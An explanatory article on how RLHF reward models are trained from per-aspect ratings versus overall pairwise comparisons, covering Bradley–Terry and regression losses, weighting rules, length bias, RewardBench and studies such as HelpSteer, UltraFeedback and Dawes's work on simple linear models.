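# Fine-Grained Multi-Attribute Ratings versus Holistic Preference Judgments

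## How ratings and comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of their answers. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet has no particular tendency to answer questions usefully or truthfully, and nobody has a formula for those qualities. Developers therefore collect judgments of sample answers, from people or from other AI models, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt (the user's question or request) and an answer, and returns a numerical score. Developers then train the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to write answers that score highly.

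Some developers ask judges to score answers separately on qualities such as correctness, coherence, verbosity and safety, while others ask only which answer is better overall.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine) and trained a reward model on the pairs. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, so a quality that the labels failed to capture could not influence this step.

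### Four kinds of label

A judge can rate one answer or compare two, and can consider overall quality or a single named aspect. Arguments about labels often conflate these two choices, but they are independent, so there are four formats.

A dataset from the chip company Nvidia contains both kinds of rating. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness, and gave four more scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A dataset from the AI company Anthropic, usually known as HH-RLHF, contains both kinds of comparison. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers in one set of conversations picked the "more helpful and honest" of two answers, which the researchers treated as meaning the better one. In a separate set,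 workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

An example makes the differences easier to see. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, illustrate their method with the question of which three gases are most common in the Earth's atmosphere. Suppose answer A reads "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon." Answer B fills a paragraph: it explains that gravity holds the atmosphere in place, puts nitrogen at 78 percent of dry air and oxygen at 21 percent, and then names carbon dioxide as the third gas. That is an error, since argon is third. A careful judge who followed HelpSteer's written guidelines might label the two answers like this:

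| Label | Used by | Answer A (short, correct) | Answer B (long, one error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Wang and colleagues, for helpfulness | 4 | 2 |
| Aspect ratings | Wang and colleagues, for four aspects | correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 1, verbosity 0 | correctness 2, coherence 4, complexity 2, verbosity 3 |
| Overall comparison | Ouyang and colleagues; Bai and colleagues, for helpfulness | better | worse |
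| Comparison on one criterion (here correctness) | Bai and colleagues, for harmfulness | better | worse |

The overall rating places each answer on a fixed scale, so it can show that two answers are both good or both useless. It doesn't show whether B lost points for the error or for the padding. The scale is also coarse, so if a judge gave both gas answers a 3, the ratings would not show which one was better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate and compare the same pairs of answers. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of cases.

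Aspect ratings show where an answer falls short, such as that B is clear but partly wrong. They don't show how to weigh correctness against detail, and they omit anything not on the list of aspects. HelpSteer, for example, has no score for safety. Some aspects also don't measure quality. A verbosity score of 3 means only that the answer is wordy for the question, and under the guidelines two answers of the same length can get different verbosity scores if their prompts call for different amounts of detail. A single aspect can also combine more than one quality. HelpSteer's "correctness" covers both freedom from error and completeness, so an answer can lose points for making a false statement or for leaving out a needed one.

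An overall comparison lets the judge register a difference too small to change a score. The label doesn't show how large the difference is unless the judge also marks a strength of preference, and it doesn't show whether either answer is good. It also omits the reason for the choice, so a judge who picks A because it is right produces the same label as one who picks A because it is short. A hurried judge may also pick the worse answer. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that workers often chose answers containing dead web links.

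Comparing two responses on a single criterion makes it clear why one was preferred, but it ignores everything else. The winner then depends on the criterion. A wins on correctness and B would win on detail, while the two hardly differ on harmfulness, so a forced choice there would be mostly noise. Training on one criterion can also make a reward model bad at judging others. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness, the models did much worse than chance on the other quality.

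### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model has to return a number for a single answer, and a comparison contains no number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, it assigns each contestant a hidden positive strength and makes the chance of winning equal to that contestant's share of the combined strength. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

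$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which implies a 69 percent chance that a judge prefers A. Training then compares this prediction with the choice the judge made, using the loss

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss is 0.37 if the judge picked A and 1.17 if the judge picked B. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs, which widens the gap between two responses' rewards when judges agree and narrows it when they are divided. The same loss works for comparisons on one criterion. The resulting percentages can be quite reliable on familiar material. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted preferences with actual ones, the predictions of reward models trained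 only on helpfulness data matched closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They shifted the rewards so that the answers written by contractors averaged 0. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the result. Comparisons between answers to the same question therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one question deserves more reward than a good answer to another.

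### From ratings to rewards

Ratings already are numbers, and a regression reward model simply learns to predict them. For an answer with true scores $s_k$ and predicted scores $\hat{s}_k$, one for each of $K$ aspects, the loss is the average squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat{s}_k - s_k)^2$$

If the model predicts a correctness of 3 for answer B and the judge gave 2, the squared error for that score is 1; if it predicts 4, the squared error is 4. The rating scale sets a zero point, which comparisons lack. Disagreement between judges over how to use the scale also affects what the model learns, since the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of their scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one regression model with five outputs, one for each HelpSteer score, and another with a single output for helpfulness.

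Ratings can be converted into comparisons by subtracting one answer's score from another's to pick a winner. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found that the converted labels worked relatively poorly for training Bradley–Terry models. Their explanation is that people who score answers one at a time have a different task in mind from people who rank them.

A model with five outputs is not yet usable as a reward, because the training algorithm needs one number to raise. Some combining rule has to merge the scores, and the simplest is a weighted sum:

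$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

If the weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for coherence, 0 for complexity and −0.1 for verbosity, and the model predicts the scores in the table exactly, answer A gets a reward of 3.6 and answer B gets 2.1. If the weights are instead 0.2 for correctness, 0.3 for coherence, 0 for complexity and 0.5 for verbosity, A gets 2.0 and B gets 3.1, so the policy would learn to write the long answer with the error in it. With complexity at zero, B gets the higher reward whenever the weight on verbosity is more than two thirds of the weight on correctness. A judge making an overall comparison also trades these attributes off against each other, but without stating the weights and perhaps differently each time.

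Wu and colleagues use a weighted sum and also attach rewards to parts of an answer. In their illustration, a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude gets −0.5 for a factual error in its first sentence and +0.5 for a correct second sentence, along with small positive rewards for relevance and completeness. The ordinary method gives the whole answer a single reward of −0.35 at its last word.

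### What the policy does with the reward

During the final stage the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. The policy that best satisfies this combined objective has an exact form, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis:

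$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ grows exponentially with its reward. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, and $\beta$ is 0.2, the reward gap of 0.8 makes the trained policy about 55 times as likely to write A as B. A 69 percent preference among judges therefore becomes near certainty in the policy's output. This helps when the reward model is right, but it also magnifies any small, consistent flaw in the reward model.

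### Length bias

The best-known flaw of this sort is length bias, a tendency to reward longer answers more than their content merits. But longer answers are often better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a vague one, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. In the gas example, B's percentages may deserve some credit, and only extra credit for B's length would be bias.

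People use the term "length bias" for effects at different stages of training. A judge has a length bias if they give a longer answer a better label because it looks more thorough. A reward model has one if it rewards length itself, whether it learned this from the labels or exaggerated a faint pattern in them. The policy's answers may then grow longer during training, though this change in behaviour could in principle come from better content. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured all three on a set of human-labelled questions. The longer answer won 55.7 percent of comparisons, length and reward had a correlation of 0.72, and the policy's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 55.7 percent does not by itself show that the judges were biased, since the longer answers may have been slightly better.

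Single cases are hard to diagnose for the same reason. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one answer to a question about American presidential elections admits ignorance, while the other is a confident paragraph that gives the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the paragraph much higher. Length may have contributed, but the paragraph also looked far more helpful, and its human author wrote in a style absent from the models' training data.

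### What RewardBench measures

Researchers most often compare reward models using *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a test with 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. Each prompt comes with two answers, one of which is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. The reward model scores each answer separately and passes if the better one gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50 percent. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25 percent.

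Our two gas answers would make a typical RewardBench item. A reward model would pass by scoring A above B, whether by 0.01 or by 5, though the exponential formula above shows that the size of the gap strongly affects the policy. RewardBench also requires a single score for each answer. If a model predicts several aspects, someone must first choose a rule for combining them, and the result depends partly on that rule.

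A high RewardBench score is therefore an imperfect guide to what training will produce. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of deliberate error, then optimised a policy against each one. They judged each policy using the other reward models in turn as the ground truth. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the policy picked the best of several sampled answers, and 0.61 under full reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different policies.

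## The case for rating each aspect separately

People who collect aspect ratings usually object that an overall comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. The reward model has to learn the reason from patterns across thousands of pairs, and it can end up relying on the wrong feature.

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer largely because of length bias, the risk that a reward model will favor long answers even when they are wrong. HelpSteer trains the model on a correctness score, which is low for a false answer however long it is, and on a separate score for verbosity. Wang and colleagues also found it "intellectually unsatisfying" to train on preferences without asking what makes an answer helpful.

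Long answers are harder to compare because they tend to go wrong in several ways at once. If one answer contains a false date and the other leaves out half of what the user asked for, two judges can agree on every fault and still disagree about which answer is worse. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on generated text in which people struggled to compare such answers reliably. AI judges seem to have the same trouble. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) observes that language models often mislabel pairs when they have to weigh several aspects together. Its method keeps the overall comparison but doesn't need a judge to pick the better answer. A model writes one answer and then rewrites it to be better or worse on named aspects, such as coverage and accuracy, so the researchers know the label before the second answer is written.

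A single label also doesn't show which part of a long answer is at fault. Wu and colleagues tested how much this information matters by training GPT-2, an early language model, to reduce toxicity alone. They used scores from Perspective, a program that rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One version of the model received a single reward for the whole text. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score that the sentence caused. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward, so the only extra information they provide is how much each sentence changed the score. The most toxic of four texts sampled per prompt scored 0.130 on average with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Some of the benefit of fine-grained feedback may therefore come from locating faults rather than from separating aspects.

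### Marking faults in the text

Wu and colleagues built their main dataset from factual questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. A worker saw the question, some Wikipedia passages, one answer from a small language model, and a human-written answer for reference. The worker marked any part of the model's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, then checked the rest against the passages and marked claims that were false or unsupported. If the answer left something out, they marked the passage sentences that contained it and noted whether the missing information was the answer itself, major background or minor background. Finally, they rewrote the answer to fix every fault. In the long gas answer, a worker might mark the sentence about gravity as irrelevant and the one about carbon dioxide as false, and record argon as missing.

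Workers couldn't mark the same stretch of text as both irrelevant and factually wrong, and they didn't have to check facts in text they had already marked irrelevant. A false claim inside an irrelevant sentence could therefore go unrecorded. This probably helps explain why factual errors made up only 24 percent of the marked stretches. When the researchers trained a reward model to detect factual errors, they left out sentences that had only an irrelevance mark, since nobody knew whether those sentences were true.

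The researchers chose 15 workers from about 70 who took a five-question test. Two workers labeled each of 300 answers so that the researchers could measure agreement. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, so the researchers used coarser units, recording irrelevance for each part of a sentence, factual error for each sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. The two workers agreed 83 percent of the time on irrelevance, 92 percent on factual error, and 85 percent on missing information. The 85 percent is less impressive than it looks because three quarters of the answers were missing something, and two workers who guessed at that rate would agree 62.5 percent of the time.

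Wu and colleagues report that annotators agreed more on every aspect than on overall comparisons, which they attribute to the aspects' more concrete definitions. But the comparisons allowed ties, giving annotators three possible answers. Annotators agree by chance less often with three options than on a yes-or-no question, so raw agreement percentages favour the aspect labels.

Even this design uses comparisons in one place. Wu and colleagues trained the reward model for completeness on pairs of answers, citing earlier evidence that people judge whole texts more reliably in pairs. They made these pairs without asking workers for them, by tracing the workers' corrected answers back to sentences in the passages and using those sentences to work out which of two new answers covered more of the needed information.

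### Scoring answers one at a time

HelpSteer's annotators gave each answer five scores, without marking the text or referring to other answers to the same prompt. Nvidia and the data company Scale AI assembled 10,459 prompts, about half by hand and half from templates, with extra weight on tasks such as summarising and rewriting a supplied text. An Nvidia model wrote four answers to each prompt.

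Scale AI recruited about 200 annotators in the United States, tested their English, and put them through a course that ended with 35 practice answers. The guidelines describe every score on every scale. For example, a correctness score of 2 means a mix of correct and incorrect information, while a 3 allows small omissions but nothing misleading. At least two people reviewed each set of scores, and Nvidia then did its own checks. After these checks, 37,120 of the roughly 41,800 answers remained.

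One worked example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light and eye damage. The guidelines give three sample answers these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the passage's first sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-sentence summary that explains why screens emit blue light | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
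| Two-sentence summary that stresses long exposure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The copied sentence is true and perfectly clear, but it isn't a summary. An overall comparison would show only that it lost, while the separate scores show that coherence wasn't the problem. However, the correctness score covers both truth and task completion, so it doesn't show which one failed. The two good summaries differ only in complexity, and the prompt doesn't call for a particular level of complexity, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either one.

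### Scoring four answers together

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, replaced human annotators with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. This is another way to stop a reward model from learning an accidental feature, and it would also help with overall comparisons.

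GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (which here means admitting uncertainty) and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues used four techniques to make the scores more consistent:

- They split the assessment into the four aspects.
- They wrote a standard for each score. On instruction-following, a 3 can mean that an answer achieves the goal but ignores a restriction, such as a required format, and a 5 means that it meets every requirement.
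- They put all four answers in the same prompt, so that GPT-4 would hold them to the same standard.
- They required a written reason with each score.

The reasons GPT-4 gave for its scores let a reader check what those scores measured. One prompt in the dataset asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a two-sentence answer that recommended the morning or afternoon, a 4 to a longer answer, and a 5 to two even longer answers. It marked down the two shorter answers for lack of detail, although the user hadn't asked for detail. This is only one case, but it shows that a preference for length can affect an instruction-following score.

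In a separate request, GPT-4 read each answer alone, suggested improvements and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. UltraFeedback therefore contains aspect scores and overall scores for the same answers, but GPT-4 saw four answers together when it gave the aspect scores. Any difference in quality between the two kinds of score could come from that rather than from separating the aspects.

### What the labels cost

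Wu and colleagues are often cited for finding that detailed feedback costs no more than comparisons. In either format, workers spent about six minutes on each question and were paid an average of $1.65 for it. At that rate, labelling the 2,853 training questions costs about $4,700. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes, so both formats are cheaper than collecting demonstrations.

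In those six minutes, however, a worker giving detailed feedback marked and rewrote one answer, while a worker giving preferences compared four answers in all six possible pairs. The detailed feedback therefore took four times as long per answer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much more a reward model can learn from one carefully marked answer than from six comparisons, and the equal times don't measure that.

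Wang and colleagues claim that HelpSteer's method saves work in a different way, because the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the number of possible pairs grows roughly with its square. Nine answers need nine sets of ratings but form 36 pairs. This is an advantage over judging every pair separately, but a judge can also rank the whole set at once, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Each HelpSteer answer also needs five scores, so rating four answers takes 20 scores, while comparing every pair takes only six judgments.

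Using AI judges affects the cost and scale of rating more than the choice of format does. UltraFeedback contains over a million aspect scores, far more than either human dataset, and Cui and colleagues argue that AI labels are cheaper and will improve as the judging models do. To check quality, they had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. On average, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 percent of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. Guessing would give 33 percent. But the students made overall comparisons, so this check provides little evidence about whether the four aspect scores measure the qualities they are named after.

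Besides the labelling, someone has to decide which faults matter for each kind of task, and Wu and colleagues concede that this takes considerable manual work. Running several reward models also takes more computing power, although in their question-answering experiment it added only about 1 percent to training time.

### How an overall verdict dilutes a criterion

In an appendix to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) express the complaint about hidden reasons mathematically to explain why their training method compares answers on one criterion at a time. They describe the analysis as informal.

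Take two short stories, and let $\Delta$ be the first story's lead over the second on one criterion, such as originality. A judge who considers only originality follows the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_{\text{criterion}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\Delta}}$$

The number $b$ is the judge's sensitivity: the higher it is, the more consistently the judge picks the better story. A judge who makes an overall comparison gives originality a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The other criteria, such as plot and dialogue, have weights of their own, and all the weights sum to 1. If $Z$ is the combined weighted lead on everything except originality, then

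$$P_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\alpha\Delta+Z)}}$$

Originality now affects the verdict only through $\alpha\Delta$, which $Z$ can reinforce, cancel or reverse. Suppose $b$ is 1, the first story leads by 2 on originality, originality has a weight of 0.2, and it is a little worse than the second story in other respects, so that $Z$ is −0.6. The first story wins 88 percent of comparisons on originality alone. Its overall lead is 0.2 × 2 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it wins only 45 percent of overall comparisons, and the overall labels are weak evidence against the more original story.

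Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. For a single comparison with winning probability $P$, the information about $\Delta$ is

$$I = \frac{(dP/d\Delta)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

Substituting the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{I_{\text{overall}}}{I_{\text{criterion}}} = \alpha^2\,\frac{P_{\text{overall}}(1-P_{\text{overall}})}{P_{\text{criterion}}(1-P_{\text{criterion}})}$$

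In the example the ratio is about 0.094, so it takes nearly 11 overall comparisons to learn as much about the difference in originality as one comparison on originality. If both kinds of comparison are close to even, the fraction on the right is about 1 and the ratio is about $\alpha^2$. With five equally weighted criteria, an overall comparison then provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about each. The ratio still overstates how much an overall comparison provides, because the calculation treats $Z$ as fixed, while in practice the reward model receives only the verdict, which doesn't show how much of it came from originality.

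This is a strong argument if the aim is to learn about originality, but a much weaker one if the aim is to learn which story is better. If the weights match what readers want, the first story is slightly worse, and a win rate of 45 percent is correct. The same formulas also allow a comparison at equal effort. With five equally weighted criteria and closely matched stories, one judgment on each criterion gives five times as much information about each criterion as five overall comparisons do. But those five judgments, added up with the right weights, estimate the overall difference no more precisely than the five overall comparisons do, and a developer has to know the weights to add them up correctly.

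The result also assumes that judges are equally sensitive in both tasks. Overall comparisons lose more than the formula implies if people become erratic when they weigh several things at once, as Wu and colleagues suggest, and less if people find originality hard to judge in isolation. The argument supports separate criteria, but not numerical ratings in particular. Motwani and colleagues prefer comparisons on each criterion, partly because judges can then put answers in order without having to use a scale consistently.

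### Adding up separate judgments

The separate judgments have to be combined, and Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, collected evidence that a simple sum does this better than an expert. Psychologists had known since the 1950s that formulas with statistically fitted weights usually predict outcomes better than experts do. Dawes argued that the weights hardly need fitting. If people choose sensible cues and know which direction is good for each, adding the cues with equal weights is often enough.

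In one study, the admissions committee of a psychology department rated applicants, and faculty members rated the same students some years later. The committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the later ones, although just 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use. An equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. The pattern held in all five studies that Dawes tabulated, with these correlations between prediction and outcome:

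| Task | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, checked on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis using a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Predicting graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Predicting faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
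| Estimating values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at integrating it. The clearest example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors examined biopsies, recorded specific features, and rated overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model that combined their recorded features did. The doctors had noticed the relevant signs but failed to combine them into a useful overall rating. The model used fitted weights, so the study supports separate ratings more directly than it supports equal weights.

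Cui and colleagues used much the same method when they averaged UltraFeedback's four aspect scores to get a single reward. But every study in Dawes's table had an outcome to check against, such as a grade or a diagnosis. Some prompts have one too, for example whether a program runs. Requests for advice, explanation or fiction usually don't, so nobody can show that the combined score was right and the overall verdict wrong.

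Dawes recommended simple sums in such cases as well, and gave an example from Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil-liberties groups objected. The two sides argued over particular bullets until researchers separated the question of what mattered from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers named three goals: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each goal. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the researchers used equal ones. The city council adopted the bullet with the best total, which stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause injury.

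Annotators rating a chatbot's answers can likewise report whether an answer is correct or wordy, and the developer can decide openly how much each matters. The Denver case shows that separate ratings can settle a dispute, but it doesn't show that equal weights are accurate. The winning bullet beat the old one on both stopping power and safety, so the weights made no difference to that comparison.

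Weights matter more when aspects conflict. Dawes notes that if two cues are uncorrelated, doubling the weight on one gives a total that has a correlation of 0.8 with the total from doubling the other, so rough weights do little harm. But if the two cues have a correlation of −0.8, the same calculation gives uncorrelated totals. Wu and colleagues found that relevance and completeness do conflict, since adding information makes an answer more complete but risks padding it. Rough weights also require knowing whether more of each cue is better or worse, and for verbosity this isn't known.

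The case for summing aspect scores also depends on what the overall judgment is for. The doctors were forecasting survival, so their ratings could be wrong. But a user's preference between two answers may be exactly what the developer wants to satisfy, in which case a sum of aspect scores only approximates it. Dawes's argument applies best where a quick verdict stands in for a more considered judgment. The outcome in the admissions study was itself an overall judgment, made by faculty who had come to know the students, with an average of nearly six raters per student. Developers could run a similar test by having experts examine a sample of answers slowly, then checking whether annotators' summed aspect scores or their quick overall verdicts came closer to the experts' conclusions.

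## The case for one overall comparison

People who favour overall comparisons argue that a judge can often recognise the better answer without being able to explain what makes it better. A direct choice reflects whatever influenced the judge, including qualities that nobody put on a list of aspects. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They chose conversation as the task partly because it is familiar.

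*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on legal work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The researchers told it to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. On some tasks, 51 practising lawyers scored each document against a rubric written by legal experts, and on others they picked the better document in each pair. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

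The lawyers picked the higher-quality document in 66.9 percent of comparisons. Rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2 percent of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling the judgments on each task widened the gap. The average rank correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score.

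The rubrics seem to have missed the differences that mattered. When Yang and colleagues checked a single criterion, documents of different quality earned the same points about three quarters of the time. But Claude's instructions had listed those differences, so a rubric could have included them too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these rubrics were flawed than that some qualities can't be listed. The advantage of comparisons was also smallest among the most senior lawyers, who presumably have the most unspoken expertise.

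Length complicates the result further, since the better documents tended to be longer. The researchers ran 300 more comparisons with the length difference reversed, and estimated that length was associated with about 66 percent of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share of the advantage would lower the 66.9 percent figure to roughly 56 percent, close to the rubrics' unadjusted figure. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because careful legal work often takes more words.

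### What Anthropic and OpenAI told their raters

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, because they wanted to test a training method without defining the words. They chose workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not screen them for agreement with the researchers. About 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the early data. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give them as good a return on their money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

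One drawback was that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic also collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmfulness, so it never asked workers to weigh one against the other in a single choice.

OpenAI gave its contractors more direction. On the labelling form for InstructGPT, they rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it broke the instructions, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the answers. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings alone, although the form also collected labels for individual aspects.

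Ouyang and colleagues don't argue at length for this choice. They followed earlier work on summarisation, and they concede that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal. They stopped using one broad aspect label, whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because contractors had to speculate about how someone would use the answer. But they replaced it with narrower questions, for example about sexual content, so this supports concrete aspects as much as overall judgments.

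The contractors also had detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but reversed this priority for the final evaluations. OpenAI set the weights only roughly, in words, and left the rest to the contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, though this isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, which measures agreement between workers and researchers.

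An experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) suggests that this kind of guidance helps. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of support. When they saw a language model's notes on the type of task and the qualities a good answer should have, their labels raised the reward model's score by 1.1 points, more than labels made without the notes. When they could consult search engines and strong language models as well, the gain was 3.2 points. A list of aspects can therefore help a judge even if the label is a single choice.

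### Trade-offs that fixed weights can't make

A developer who adds up aspect scores has to choose the weights in advance, while a judge comparing whole answers can adapt them to the case. For example, OpenAI told contractors in its final evaluations to usually favour the more truthful and harmless answer. They were to favour the more helpful one, however, if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't high-stakes, as medical or legal advice would be. Two pairs of answers with identical scores can therefore have different winners if only one task is high-stakes, so weights that reproduced this rule would have to change with the prompt.

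Fixed weights can fail even when the stakes stay the same. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and judges score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and for safety. The developer wants a simple rule: a safety score below 2 disqualifies an answer, and otherwise the more helpful answer wins. Write the scores as (helpfulness, safety) and consider two pairs:

- An answer that is no use but does no serious harm, (0, 2), must beat one that clears the drain by mixing cleaners that give off toxic gas, (4, 1).
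- Full instructions that forget to mention gloves, (4, 3), must beat a perfectly safe suggestion to call a plumber, (1, 4).

Let $w_h$ be the weight on helpfulness and $w_s$ the weight on safety. The first pair requires

$$2w_s > 4w_h + w_s, \quad \text{so} \quad w_s > 4w_h$$

and the second requires

$$4w_h + 3w_s > w_h + 4w_s, \quad \text{so} \quad w_s < 3w_h$$

The weight on helpfulness must be positive, since the more helpful of two equally safe answers should win. Safety would then have to weigh more than four times as much as helpfulness and less than three times as much, which is impossible. Here is what happens with three different safety weights when helpfulness has a weight of 1:

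| Safety weight | (0, 2) against (4, 1) | (4, 3) against (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 6, wrong winner | 10 to 9, right winner |
| 3.5 | 7 to 7.5, wrong winner | 14.5 to 15, wrong winner |
| 5 | 10 to 9, right winner | 19 to 21, wrong winner |

A judge who understands the rule can pick the right answer in both pairs without arithmetic. A reward model can learn from those choices because its reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of two scores.

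This rules out a fixed weighted sum but not aspect ratings in general. A developer could use the helpfulness score as the reward and add 10 points whenever safety is at least 2. The first pair would then score 10 to 4 and the second 14 to 11, which puts the better answer ahead in both. The developer could also treat safety as a constraint on training. Separate scores have an advantage here, since the developer can raise the threshold from 2 to 3 without collecting new labels. With overall comparisons, the reward model has to learn the threshold from examples, which is difficult if few answers fall near it.

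But the developer must work out the rule before writing such a formula. Advocates of overall comparisons can reply that most trade-offs in ordinary conversation are less clear-cut than this one, and that a judge can make them case by case before anyone has written a rule for them.

### Differences too small for the scale

The best evidence that comparisons can separate answers with equal scores comes from Nvidia's paired ratings and comparisons. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each answer on the five HelpSteer scales. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt in sequence because the researchers found that this improved calibration, so even these ratings involved some comparison.

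For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators scored both answers on the five attributes and then said which was better overall. They could call either one slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid. Wang and colleagues left out a "both equal" option to stop annotators from staying neutral. They also asked annotators to explain each choice in writing.

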